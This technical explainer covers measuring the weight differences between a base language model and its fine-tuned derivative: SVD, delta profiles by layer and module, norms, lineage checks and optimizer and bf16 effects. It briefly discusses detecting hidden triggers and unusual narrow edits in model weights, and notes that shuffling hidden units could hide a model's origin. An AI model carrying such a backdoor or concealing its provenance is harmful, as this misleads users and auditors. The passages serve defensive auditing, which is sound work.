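# What fine-tuning leaves in a language model's weights: delta profiles by layer and module

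## Checkpoints, layers and what a weight delta is

A language model is stored as a few hundred matrices of numbers called weights, along with some vectors. Training adjusts these numbers, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of all of them at one moment. Developers who need a model for a particular purpose usually download a published checkpoint, called the base model, and train it further instead of starting from scratch. The resulting checkpoint is called a derivative. Subtracting each matrix in the base model from its counterpart in the derivative gives the weight delta, written ΔW, which is the net effect of every change made to the weights in between.

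Suppose a publisher uploads a checkpoint and describes it as an ordinary fine-tune of a well-known base model with 8 billion weights. Someone who knows how large the delta from such a fine-tune usually is, and how it is usually spread across layers and matrices, can recognize a delta that the stated training does not explain, such as one that is fifty times too large or confined to a single layer.

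Documentation rarely settles which model a checkpoint was fine-tuned from. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which describes the record of which models were fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system". Publishers can name the base model in a field, but nobody verifies it. A licence audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), found that field filled in for 29.6% of 1.92 million models and training data declared for only 7.1%. In at least one case, comparing weights has exposed a bad claim. Reflection-70B was publicized in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune, but volunteers checked its weights against other models' and showed that the claims did not hold up. Even so, *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as a worse failure than a missed detection, which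 is a good reason to learn what ordinary deltas look like before looking for unusual ones.

### The parts of a transformer

Most open language models are decoder-only transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table supplies a vector for each token, and that vector passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix, computes a result, and adds that result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the output head turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to predict the next token.

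A layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward. Attention moves information between tokens. The query, key and value projections each turn a token's residual vector into a shorter vector. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one, which set how much of each earlier token's value to bring across. The output projection maps the combined values back into the residual stream. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of which tokens to draw on is separate from the choice of what to carry. So changing the query and key matrices alters where information comes from, and changing the value and output matrices alters what arrives.

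The feed-forward block works on each token alone. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the form that Llama-style models use:

W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ]

Here x is the block's input vector. The gate and up projections each map it to a longer vector. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves strongly negative ones close to zero. The ⊙ operation multiplies the two expanded vectors entry by entry, so the gate turns parts of the up vector on or off. The down projection returns the product to the width of the residual stream.

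Before each block, a norm rescales the vector and multiplies it by a short list of learned gains. The norms hold very few of the model's weights, and the seven projections hold most of them, in unequal shares. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, a feed-forward width of 14,336, and 32 query heads that share 8 key and value heads. The widths and head counts determine the shapes of the projection matrices.

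| Module type | Shape (output × input) | Share of the layer's projection weights |
|---|---|---|
| query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 7.7% |
| key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1.9% |
| value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1.9% |
| output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 7.7% |
| gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 26.9% |
| up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 26.9% |
| down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 26.9% |

Feed-forward matrices hold about four fifths of a layer's weights. If fine-tuning changed every weight by the same amount, these matrices would account for about four fifths of the layer's total squared change because of their size alone.

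### How a derivative comes about

Pretraining produces the first usable checkpoint by teaching the model to predict the next token in a large body of raw text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining the Allen Institute for AI's model family of the same name on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then trained the models on 100 billion tokens weighted towards maths, code and question answering, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens that included long documents. Continued pretraining applies the same next-token objective to more raw text, often in a new domain or language, and usually starts from somebody else's checkpoint.

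Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three kinds of optimization. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, and mainly teaches it the format of a reply and the basics of following instructions. Preference tuning works on whole answers and shifts their style towards what people like. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect human judgments of which answer is better, train a reward model to predict them, and train the language model to score well on that reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The newest kind, reinforcement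 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards the model only when a program confirms that an answer is correct, as it can for a sum or a formatting rule. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLVR under that name.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a method of updating weights that can be used in any of these stages. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) instead froze each weight matrix and trained two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A developer can merge that product into the weights before publishing. The merged file has the same format as any other checkpoint, so only the delta still shows how the model was trained.

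Developers run these stages in sequence. The Tülu 3 release contains separate SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints built on Llama 3.1. Olmo 3 comes with a checkpoint for every stage and an RL-Zero variant trained with RLVR directly from the base model. Public checkpoints like these let researchers measure the effect of a single stage whose data and recipe are documented.

### What to subtract from what

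For each matrix, ΔW is the derivative's version minus the base model's version. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights* that when a vector a enters the matrix, the output shifts by exactly ΔW·a. ΔW therefore describes how the matrix's output changes for the same incoming vector. In a full model, the incoming vector also changes slightly because earlier layers have changed.

Subtracting one matrix from another makes sense only if they have the same shape and role. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of two medical fine-tunes, checked this before measuring anything. It matched 319 matrices between Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT and its medical descendant MedGemma-4B-IT, with no failures: 238 in the text decoder and 81 in the image-handling parts.

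A weight delta also depends on which checkpoint is subtracted. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures each released stage against the checkpoint just before it. SFT moves the weights by roughly a tenth of their norm and DPO by a thousandth or less, so subtracting the original base model from a DPO checkpoint gives a delta that is almost entirely due to SFT.

However, two checkpoints can have matching shapes without one being descended from the other. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the released SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its stated base model and found a cosine of 0.00 across all 112 matrices. Cosine is 1 for weights that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The two models do not share a random starting point. The true parent appears to be a checkpoint from the third of several mid-training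 runs, published on a side branch, which has a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model. The delta between the unrelated models still resembled a fine-tuning delta. Its stable rank, a number that is low when a few directions dominate, was 0.077 of the maximum, against 0.080 for the real SFT delta. An auditor who looked only at the shape of the spectrum could have mistaken the mismatched pair for an ordinary fine-tune.

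### Singular value decomposition by hand

A single delta matrix can hold tens of millions of entries, too many to read one by one. Singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each piece takes input along one direction and produces output along one direction, and its singular value is the factor by which it scales the input along that direction.

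| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Base model W | 0.50, −0.20 | 0.10, 0.30 |
| Derivative | 0.53, −0.20 | 0.14, 0.35 |
| ΔW | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.05 |

The singular values of ΔW are the square roots of the eigenvalues of ΔWᵀΔW, where ΔWᵀ is the transpose of ΔW (its rows and columns swapped). This product has rows (0.0025, 0.0020) and (0.0020, 0.0025). An eigenvector is a vector that the product stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Because the two diagonal entries are equal and the two off-diagonal entries are equal, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their eigenvalues are 0.0025 + 0.0020 = 0.0045 and 0.0025 − 0.0020 = 0.0005, so the singular values are about 0.067 and 0.022.

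To find the output directions, apply ΔW to the two inputs. The input (1, 1) gives (0.03, 0.09), which points along (1, 3). The input (1, −1) gives (0.03, −0.01), which points along (3, −1) and is a third as long. Scaled to length one, the input directions are the right singular vectors and the output directions are the left singular vectors. Each pair, multiplied out and weighted by its singular value, makes one piece:

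| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Piece with singular value 0.067 | 0.015, 0.015 | 0.045, 0.045 |
| Piece with singular value 0.022 | 0.015, −0.015 | −0.005, 0.005 |
| Sum, equal to ΔW | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.05 |

The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, which is 0.0050 here and is often called the energy of the matrix. The stronger piece accounts for 0.0045 of it, or 90%. This delta therefore mainly pushes the output along (1, 3) when the input has a component along (1, 1), which is hard to see from the four entries.

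A query matrix in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 singular values instead of two, but they are read the same way. The output and down projections write to the residual stream, so their left singular vectors are directions in the stream itself. Zhong and Raghunathan take the vectors with the largest singular values from every layer and watch for activations that line up with them unusually well, to catch hidden triggers in models whose training data is secret.

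### The delta profile

A delta profile arranges such measurements by layer and module type. For a model with 32 layers and seven projections per layer, its basic form is a grid of 32 × 7 = 224 cells, each with one number.

| Layer | query | key | value | output | gate | up | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
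| 31 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |

The grids for other models differ only in the number of rows. The text decoder of Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers and so 238 cells, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 196 cells. Each column shows how the change varies with depth, and each row compares the module types at one depth. A narrow edit to a single matrix would produce one cell that differs sharply from its neighbours.

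The usual first measure for a cell is the relative norm, the size of ΔW as a fraction of the size of W. In the 2×2 example it is 0.11. For MedGemma, *Beyond Endpoint Gains* pools each column over all decoder layers and reports 0.37 for the query, key and down projections, 0.34 for value and output, 0.26 for gate and 0.24 for up. Every module type changed, and attention changed somewhat more. A column's share of the total energy shows where most of the change is. In MedGemma, attention holds 16.7% of the decoder's projection weights but 35.0% of the energy. In HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it holds 12.6% of the weights and 12.2% of the energy, which is close to an even spread. Because these two medical fine-tunes differ this much, a single example is a poor guide to what is normal.

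Two cells can have the same relative norm even if one has a small change to every weight and the other has a larger change to a few. The exact-zero fraction, the share of entries that are identical in both checkpoints, distinguishes these cases (it is one in four in the 2×2 example). The singular values show whether the change lies along a few directions, as a LoRA update must, or thousands. Interpreting them requires a noise baseline, the value that a random matrix of the same shape would give. Two fine-tunes can match in size, sparsity and spectrum and still have moved the weights towards quite different behaviour. The singular vectors, or the cosine between the two deltas at the same cell, can show this difference in direction.

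The embeddings, output head and normalization weights fall outside the grid, but a profile should list them beside it. Altaf and *Beyond Endpoint Gains* both leave the embeddings and output head out of their main measurements, which is convenient but can hide large changes. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) found the largest shifts in these two places after teaching a model Tibetan through continued pretraining and then SFT. That study reports absolute norms, which favour large matrices, and these two are usually the largest in a model, so the ranking probably overstates how much they changed relative to other weights.

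The seven columns fit only dense transformers, in which every token passes through every weight matrix. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) fine-tuned a model that also contains Mamba layers, a recurrent alternative to attention, and shared experts, which are feed-forward blocks that process every token, while other experts process only some. In the 16-bit version, the input projections of the Mamba layers accounted for 52% of the squared change, the shared experts for 43% and attention for 6%, so a grid with only the seven standard columns would have left out most of the change.

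## Measuring the size and direction of a change

Each cell of a delta profile holds one number, which can be calculated from the matrix of differences, ΔW, in several ways. The table lists eight measures for a ΔW with m rows and n columns, where Δᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j. The last column gives their values for the 2×2 example, where ΔW has rows (0.03, 0.00) and (0.04, 0.05).

| Measure | Formula | Range | 2×2 example |
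|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm ‖ΔW‖ | √(sum of all Δᵢⱼ²) | 0 upwards | 0.071 |
| Relative norm r | ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ | 0 upwards | 0.11 |
| Root-mean-square (RMS) change | ‖ΔW‖ / √(mn) | 0 to the largest entry | 0.035 |
| Largest entry | largest Δᵢⱼ, ignoring sign | RMS change to ‖ΔW‖ | 0.05 |
| Spectral norm | largest singular value of ΔW | ‖ΔW‖ / √(smaller of m and n) to ‖ΔW‖ | 0.067 |
| Norm of row i | √(sum of Δᵢⱼ² over j) | 0 to ‖ΔW‖ | 0.030 and 0.064 |
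| Exact-zero fraction | share of entries with Δᵢⱼ = 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 |
| Cosine of W and W+ΔW | ⟨W, W+ΔW⟩ / (‖W‖ ‖W+ΔW‖) | −1 to 1 | 0.998 |

The angle brackets stand for multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products.

### The size of a whole matrix

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so it grows with the number of entries. Suppose fine-tuning changes every weight in Llama 3 8B by 0.0001. The change to a key projection then has a Frobenius norm of 0.20 and the change to a gate projection has one of 0.77, only because the gate matrix has 14 times as many entries. The RMS change is 0.0001 for both.

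A raw norm is often easier to interpret when converted to an RMS change. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report one raw norm per layer for the four attention matrices together. In their fine-tune of OLMo 2 13B, this norm rises from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. Each of the four matrices is 5,120 × 5,120, so a norm of 0.10 is an RMS change of about 0.00001 per weight.

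The RMS change doesn't account for the original size of the weights. A change of 0.0001 is 1% of a typical weight of 0.01 but 0.1% of a typical weight of 0.1. Relative norm accounts for this, but it can mislead when the base matrix is close to zero, because even a small change then gives a large ratio.

None of these measures captures direction. Altaf showed how much direction matters by adding random noise to Qwen3-0.6B, scaled in every projection matrix to the Frobenius norm of the model's real post-training update. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. A random update with the real update's singular values scored 5.8%. The real update produces the instruct model, which scores 64.5% in its own chat format. The random updates reduced accuracy this much even though they disturbed the model's predictions less than the real update did.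 Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with the random updates and to 50.1 with the real one.

### Changes concentrated in a few places

The largest entry reveals isolated jumps that an average hides. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter model during SFT on maths and found moderate, fairly smooth changes early on, but very large ones with sharp spikes after too much training. Because this measure depends on a single weight among millions, it is best read next to the RMS change. In a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of Gaussian noise, the largest entry is about five times the RMS value, so a ratio of fifty would suggest that a few weights moved far more than the rest.

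The spectral norm is the most that ΔW can stretch an input vector of length one. For 2,048 × 2,048 deltas with the same Frobenius norm, the spectral norm is about 23 times higher for a delta with only one direction than for random noise. Squaring the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm gives the stable rank. The spectral norm ignores every direction but the strongest, and it doesn't measure whether real inputs ever point that way. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared sparsity, Frobenius norm, spectral norm and stable rank after reinforcement learning with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. The weight changes had substantially different geometries, but these differences did not lead to systematically more forgetting.

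Row norms are useful because rows often have a meaning. Each row of a gate or up projection feeds one hidden unit of the feed-forward block, and each row of the embedding table belongs to one token. In the down projection, hidden units correspond to columns, so column norms are used there. If one of the 14,336 rows of a gate matrix changes by half its own length and the others stay fixed, the relative norm of the change across the whole matrix is only 0.4%. This is as small as for an ordinary DPO update, so row norms are needed to tell the two apart.

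In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used row norms this way on a small transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. After fine-tuning it to predict forces, they selected the 20% of neurons whose weights had changed most. Those neurons now carried less information about a planet's speed and orbital radius, but their information about its mass was intact. Row norms are less helpful when a change is spread across all rows, as happens when every hidden unit learns to respond to the same new input direction.

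The exact-zero fraction can overstate the share of weights that training left alone, because rounding in bf16 can also erase small updates. Altaf found 38.8% exact zeros in the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B and 51.6% in its reinforcement learning stage. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had 14.0%, and the other instruct releases had between 1.5% and 3.1%.

The count of exact zeros also depends on file formats. OLMo 2 1B's SFT stage has 0.0% exact zeros, but its parent checkpoint is in fp32. Most fp32 numbers have no exact bf16 equivalent, so converting a file to bf16 makes nearly every weight look changed even without training. Rounding both checkpoints to bf16 before comparing them removes this artefact. Even with fp32 master weights, Shiromani's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B left about 4% of entries unchanged, because they belonged to vocabulary rows that the training never used.

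### How cosine relates to relative norm

Cosine and relative norm are closely linked when ΔW is orthogonal to W, meaning that ⟨W, ΔW⟩ = 0. In that case ⟨W, W+ΔW⟩ is simply ‖W‖². By Pythagoras, the new matrix has length

‖W+ΔW‖ = √(‖W‖² + ‖ΔW‖²) = ‖W‖ √(1 + r²)

Dividing ‖W‖² by the product of the two lengths gives

cosine = 1 / √(1 + r²)

A reasonable first guess is that a fine-tuning update is orthogonal to the original weights, because large unrelated matrices are nearly orthogonal. Two unrelated 2,048 × 2,048 matrices with entries centred on zero typically have a cosine of about ±0.0005. A fine-tuning update is not random, so the guess needs checking. For the SFT stage of OLMo 2 1B, Altaf measured a relative norm of 9.8%. If the update is orthogonal, the cosine between the weights before and after SFT should be 1/√(1 + 0.0096) = 0.995, which matches the measured value.

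The 2×2 example shows what happens when the guess is wrong. With r = 0.113 the formula gives 0.994, but the true cosine is 0.998. This ΔW has a cosine of 0.77 with W, so much of the change makes W longer without turning it. If c is the cosine between W and ΔW, the general formula is

cosine of W and W+ΔW = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²)

When a small change with relative norm r is orthogonal to the original weights, the cosine is about 1 − r²/2, so cosine is a poor measure of small updates. A DPO stage with r = 0.4% lowers it by only eight millionths. Cosine also doesn't measure changes in scale. Doubling every weight in a matrix gives a relative norm of 100% but a cosine of exactly 1.

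The same algebra gives the relative norm for two unrelated matrices A and B. The squared length of their difference is

‖B − A‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, B⟩

If matrices A and B have equal norms and a cosine near zero, the squared norm of their difference, ‖B − A‖², is about 2‖A‖². The relative norm, ‖B − A‖/‖A‖, is therefore about √2, or 141%. If the cosine is still near zero but B's norm is k times A's, the relative norm is about √(1 + k²), which is 112% for k = 0.5 and 224% for k = 2.

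Heavily trained derivatives can approach or exceed that level. Altaf reports relative norms of 89% and 92% for two Qwen2.5-Coder models and 156% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The cosines of these three models with their bases lie between 0.20 and 0.60. For the coding models, the orthogonal formula would predict a cosine of about 0.74, which is too high. Their weights are better described as having changed direction while keeping roughly the same norm. For two matrices of equal norm, r = √(2(1 − cosine)), so relative norms of 89% and 92% correspond to cosines of 0.60 and 0.58. The maths model's weights must also have grown in norm, because r cannot exceed 141% when the norm stays the same and the cosine is positive.

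### Why the lineage check comes first

A lineage check tests whether the two checkpoints are related, most simply by computing the cosine between their weights. It belongs before every other measurement because subtracting one model's weights from another's works just as smoothly when the models are unrelated, and can still produce believable results.

The OLMo 2 1B mismatch is the clearest example. The model card, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, describes the main revision as the final checkpoint and a starting point for fine-tuning. It also says that the model comes from the third of three mid-training runs, without merging, and that the first two runs were only exploratory. The main revision should therefore be the same model as the third run's last checkpoint, but only the third run's last checkpoint is related to the released SFT checkpoint. The card does not explain the discrepancy, and Altaf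 had not confirmed its cause with the maintainers.

Stable rank could not reveal the mismatch, because it was less than a quarter of the random-noise value for both the false delta and the real one. The relative norm would have been a warning sign, since it should be near 141% if the two models have weights of similar size. But a large relative norm does not prove a mismatch, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has an even larger one and does descend from its stated base. Its cosine with that base confirms the relationship, because it is at least 0.20, hundreds of times what chance would produce in matrices this large.

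This mistake is easy to make. Zhao and colleagues list the same base and SFT pair among the models whose internal activations they compare. If they loaded the main revision that Altaf examined, their 1B comparison was between two unrelated models. The problem would not affect their weight-change measurements, which come from fine-tunes they ran themselves.

A high cosine shows that two checkpoints share an ancestor, but does not prove that one descends directly from the other. The SFT checkpoint also has a cosine of 0.991 with the two exploratory runs, which are siblings of its parent. By the orthogonal formula, that corresponds to a relative norm of about 13.5%, so subtracting a sibling would overstate the SFT change by more than a third. Among several candidates, the one with the highest cosine is the best guess at the parent.

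The check should use the large projection matrices. Norm gains usually start at 1 and stay positive, so unrelated models can have very similar gain vectors.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of check into a statistical test. The test pairs the rows of one model's matrix with the rows of the other's to maximize total cosine similarity. In related models, each row tends to pair with the row in the same position. In independently trained models, the pairing is random, which yields an exact p-value. Across 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs. They still worked on Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion more tokens after Llama 2. A model trained from its own random initialization on another model's outputs counts as independent, because it inherits no weights.

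### When subtraction is meaningless

Even a true derivative of the base model can give a meaningless delta if the same position in the two files no longer refers to the same thing. The order of hidden units in a feed-forward block is arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues point out that shuffling the rows of the gate and up projections, and the columns of the down projection in the same way, leaves the block's function unchanged. Subtracting the base model then compares each hidden unit with a different one, so the three feed-forward matrices would show cosines near 0 and relative norms near 141%. The attention matrices would still match, which suggests that the hidden units were reordered.

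Ordinary training does not shuffle hidden units, but someone hiding a model's origin might. A second test by Zhu and colleagues handles this by matching the two models' hidden units through their activations on the same inputs. An auditor can then undo the shuffle and subtract the weights as usual.

Rotations cause similar trouble in attention. Within one head, let V be the value matrix and O the output matrix. Multiplying V by an invertible matrix A and O by its inverse gives

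(O A⁻¹)(A V) = O V

An attention head's value and output matrices can both change without changing the information the head carries, provided the output matrix corrects for the change in the value matrix. When several heads share a value matrix, all of their output matrices need the same correction. Comparing the product OV across checkpoints avoids counting these changes. In a simpler case, doubling the up projection and halving the down projection leaves the block's output the same, but the relative norms of the changes are 100% and 50%. The cosine between the old and new weights is 1 for both matrices, which shows that only their scale changed.

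Other problems come from how developers package the files. One checkpoint may store query, key and value in a fused matrix, while another stores them separately. Names and configurations can also differ between releases of the same model family. Shiromani found that the standard loading software did not recognize the configuration of one Olmo 3 checkpoint, and had to match the matrices by name directly from the files, which worked for all of them.

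Some models use a single matrix as both the embedding table and the output head, an arrangement called tied weights. Shiromani counts such a matrix once. Counting it twice would double its contribution to any total. If a derivative unties the two, the auditor must subtract the base's shared matrix from each. If a derivative's vocabulary has changed, the auditor must match embedding rows by token before subtracting.

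Matrices of different shapes cannot be subtracted, even if their models are related. For example, no ordinary ΔW exists between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta made by pruning the 8B model (removing parts of it). Zhu and colleagues could still identify which layers of the larger model the smaller one's layers came from.

### How averaging changes the result

A model-wide figure has to combine hundreds of cells, and the result depends on the method. Averaging the relative norms counts every matrix equally. Pooling, which divides the sum of the squared changes by the sum of the squared base weights and takes the square root, gives large matrices more influence. Suppose two of the seven projections in a Llama 3 8B layer change by 8% and the other five by 2%, and that the base weights have the same typical size everywhere. The average is 3.7% whichever two change by 8%, but the pooled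 figure is about 2.5% if those two are the key and value projections and about 6.0% if they are MLP projections.

| Projections that change by 8% | Average of the seven relative norms | Pooled relative norm |
|---|---|---|
| key and value | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| gate and up | 3.7% | 6.0% |

The average is the same in both cases, while the pooled figure more than doubles when the change is in the larger matrices. Both methods are valid, but readers cannot compare figures from different papers unless each paper names the method it used.

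Published figures for OLMo 2 1B differ for reasons like these. Altaf reports relative norms of 0.4% for the DPO stage and 0.3% for reinforcement learning, averaged over the projection matrices. Shiromani reports 0.085% and 0.053% for the same stages, pooled over every weight in the model, including embeddings. The extra weights alone could explain the roughly fivefold gap at the DPO stage only if their total squared size were about twenty times that of the projections. Neither paper separates the effect of including these weights from the effect of averaging instead of pooling. The fractions of weights with exactly zero change differ less, at 39% and 52% in Altaf's figures and 48% and 60% in Shiromani's.

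Zhao and colleagues report raw norms without dividing them by the size of the base weights, so their rising curve could partly reflect larger weights in the later layers. They also leave out the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a layer's weights.

The main danger in looking for an unusual edit is that any total can hide it. Internò and colleagues found relative changes of about 10% in the deep blocks of their model, while the average over the whole model stayed low. A single altered matrix is even harder to spot in a total. If every projection in Llama 3 8B changes by 1%, except for one key matrix that changes by 10%, the average over all 224 cells is 1.04% and the pooled figure is 1.03%, although the value for that matrix in the grid is ten times that of its neighbours.

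## How the optimizer and number format shape a delta

Some features of a delta come from the training software, regardless of the training data. The optimizer limits how far each weight can move in one step, and the number format determines which of those changes appear in the saved file. An auditor who knows the learning rate, the number of steps and the precision can roughly estimate the delta's size and how many of its entries are exactly zero.

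### One AdamW step

Most language-model training uses an optimizer called AdamW. At each step, every weight w has a gradient g, the slope of the training loss as that weight changes. AdamW keeps two running averages per weight, m for recent gradients and v for their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark averages corrected for having started at zero.

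Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.003 at every step. Then m̂ and √v̂ are both 0.003, their ratio is 1, and the weight moves by η each step. With a gradient of 0.3, both would be a hundred times larger and the weight would still move by η. Plain gradient descent moves a weight by ηg, so its step grows with the gradient. If the gradient keeps switching sign, m̂ stays near zero while v̂ does not, so the weight hardly moves.

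The ratio can exceed 1 for a while, because m reacts faster than v when gradients change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) derives an upper limit. m̂ is a weighted average of past gradients, and v̂ is a weighted average of their squares. With the common defaults β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, each gradient's weight in v̂ is at least a hundredth of its weight in m̂. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so v̂ is at least m̂²/100 and the step is at most 10η. With β₂ = 0.95, the setting used for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, the limit is 1.41η. A tighter calculation in the same paper lowers the two limits to 7.3η and 1.16η.

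Steps near the upper limit are rare with β₂ = 0.999. Miahi and Belilovsky had to feed Adam 100,000 near-zero gradients and then a run of large ones to push the ratio to 6.6. The embedding row of a rare token can come closer to the limit than most weights, because its gradient may be zero for hundreds of steps and then jump. If the gradient jumps to g after a long run of zeros, the first step is about η × 0.1g/√(0.001g²), or 3.2η.

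Adam's steps are usually well below η. *AdaMuon* (2025) puts their RMS size at about 0.2η. If gradients were pure noise, it would be η√((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), or about 0.23η for β₁ = 0.9. The two values are close, which suggests that most of a typical gradient is noise from the choice of training examples.

### From one step to a thousand

With a learning rate of η = 10⁻⁵ and T = 1,000 steps, a weight of 0.02 moves by ηT = 0.01, half its original size, if all the gradients point the same way. If their signs are random, most of the movement cancels, and the typical distance is η√T = 0.00032, or 1.6% of the weight. AdamW spreads each gradient over about ten steps, which makes each noisy step smaller but also makes neighbouring steps point in similar directions. Over a long run these two effects cancel, so the smaller steps do not reduce the typical distance.

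Real fine-tunes are closer to the random case. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B at three constant learning rates and measured the distance from the base model every 50 steps. Between step 50 and step 600, that distance would grow 12-fold if the steps were aligned and 3.5-fold if they were random. It grew 3.2- to 3.4-fold in the DPO runs. In the SFT runs, it grew 5.4-fold at the lowest learning rate, 4.3-fold at the middle one and 3.1-fold at the highest, so only SFT at the lowest learning rate shows much sustained drift.

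The measured delta sizes are also much closer to the estimate for random steps than to the one for aligned steps. Miahi and Belilovsky report a mean absolute weight of 0.0145 for this model, which implies an RMS weight of roughly 0.018. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 600 random steps should give a delta with a relative norm of about 0.7%, and 600 aligned steps about 17%. Shiromani measured 0.60% for SFT and 0.29% for DPO.

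Most recipes lower the learning rate during training. Compared with a constant rate, a linear decay to zero halves the distance the weights move if the updates are aligned, and cuts it to 58% if they are random. In Shiromani's DPO runs, decay cut the distance to 57% and 59% of the constant-rate value. In a matching pair of SFT runs, the figure was 77%, which neither formula predicts.

AdamW tends to move all weights by similar absolute amounts, so matrices with smaller weights tend to have larger relative delta norms. Comparing RMS changes shows whether training moved one matrix's weights further than another's.

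### The part that comes from weight decay

The last term of the update, −ηλw, shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ at each step. If nothing else happened, T steps would leave

W_T = (1 − ηλ)^T W ≈ (1 − ηλT) W

so weight decay contributes about −ηλT·W to the delta. With a changing learning rate, the sum of all the learning rates replaces ηT. For η = 10⁻⁵, T = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, the shrinkage is 0.1% of W. That is slightly more than the whole DPO delta of OLMo 2 1B, which Shiromani puts at 0.085%. The published recipe for that DPO stage sets weight decay to zero, so shrinkage is not part of its delta.

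This component points exactly opposite to W and has the same singular vectors. An auditor can estimate it by dividing ⟨W, ΔW⟩ by ‖W‖² in each cell of the grid. In the example, the result should be near −0.001 everywhere. If the whole delta has a relative norm of 1%, its cosine with W is then about −0.1, far larger in magnitude than chance would produce. Gradient updates can also increase or decrease a matrix's norm, so the same small negative value across all cells is much stronger evidence of weight decay than one negative cell.

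### Why bf16 loses small steps

A bf16 number has 8 significant bits, which allows 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The weight 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are 0.00012 apart. Rounding to the nearest value restores the original weight unless the change exceeds half that gap, about 0.00006. A step of 10⁻⁵ is about a sixth of this threshold, so it leaves the weight unchanged.

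The gap between adjacent representable values grows with the weight's magnitude, so a larger weight needs a larger step to change. The table lists sizes in millionths, so a step of 10⁻⁵ appears as 10.

| Weight | Gap to the next bf16 value | Change needed to reach it | Aligned steps of 10 needed if they can accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 31 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 122 | 61 | 7 |
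| 0.1 | 488 | 244 | 25 |

As a rule, rounding erases a step smaller than 1/512 of the weight but not one larger than 1/256. Between those limits, the outcome depends on where the weight lies between two powers of two.

If the trainer keeps fp32 master weights, small steps add up in the 32-bit copy. With aligned steps of 10⁻⁵, the bf16 version of the 0.02 weight changes after seven steps, and a thousand steps would move the weight by half its size. Without master weights, the optimizer writes each result straight back into bf16, where rounding removes the step, so the same thousand steps would leave the weight unchanged.

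### Training without fp32 master weights

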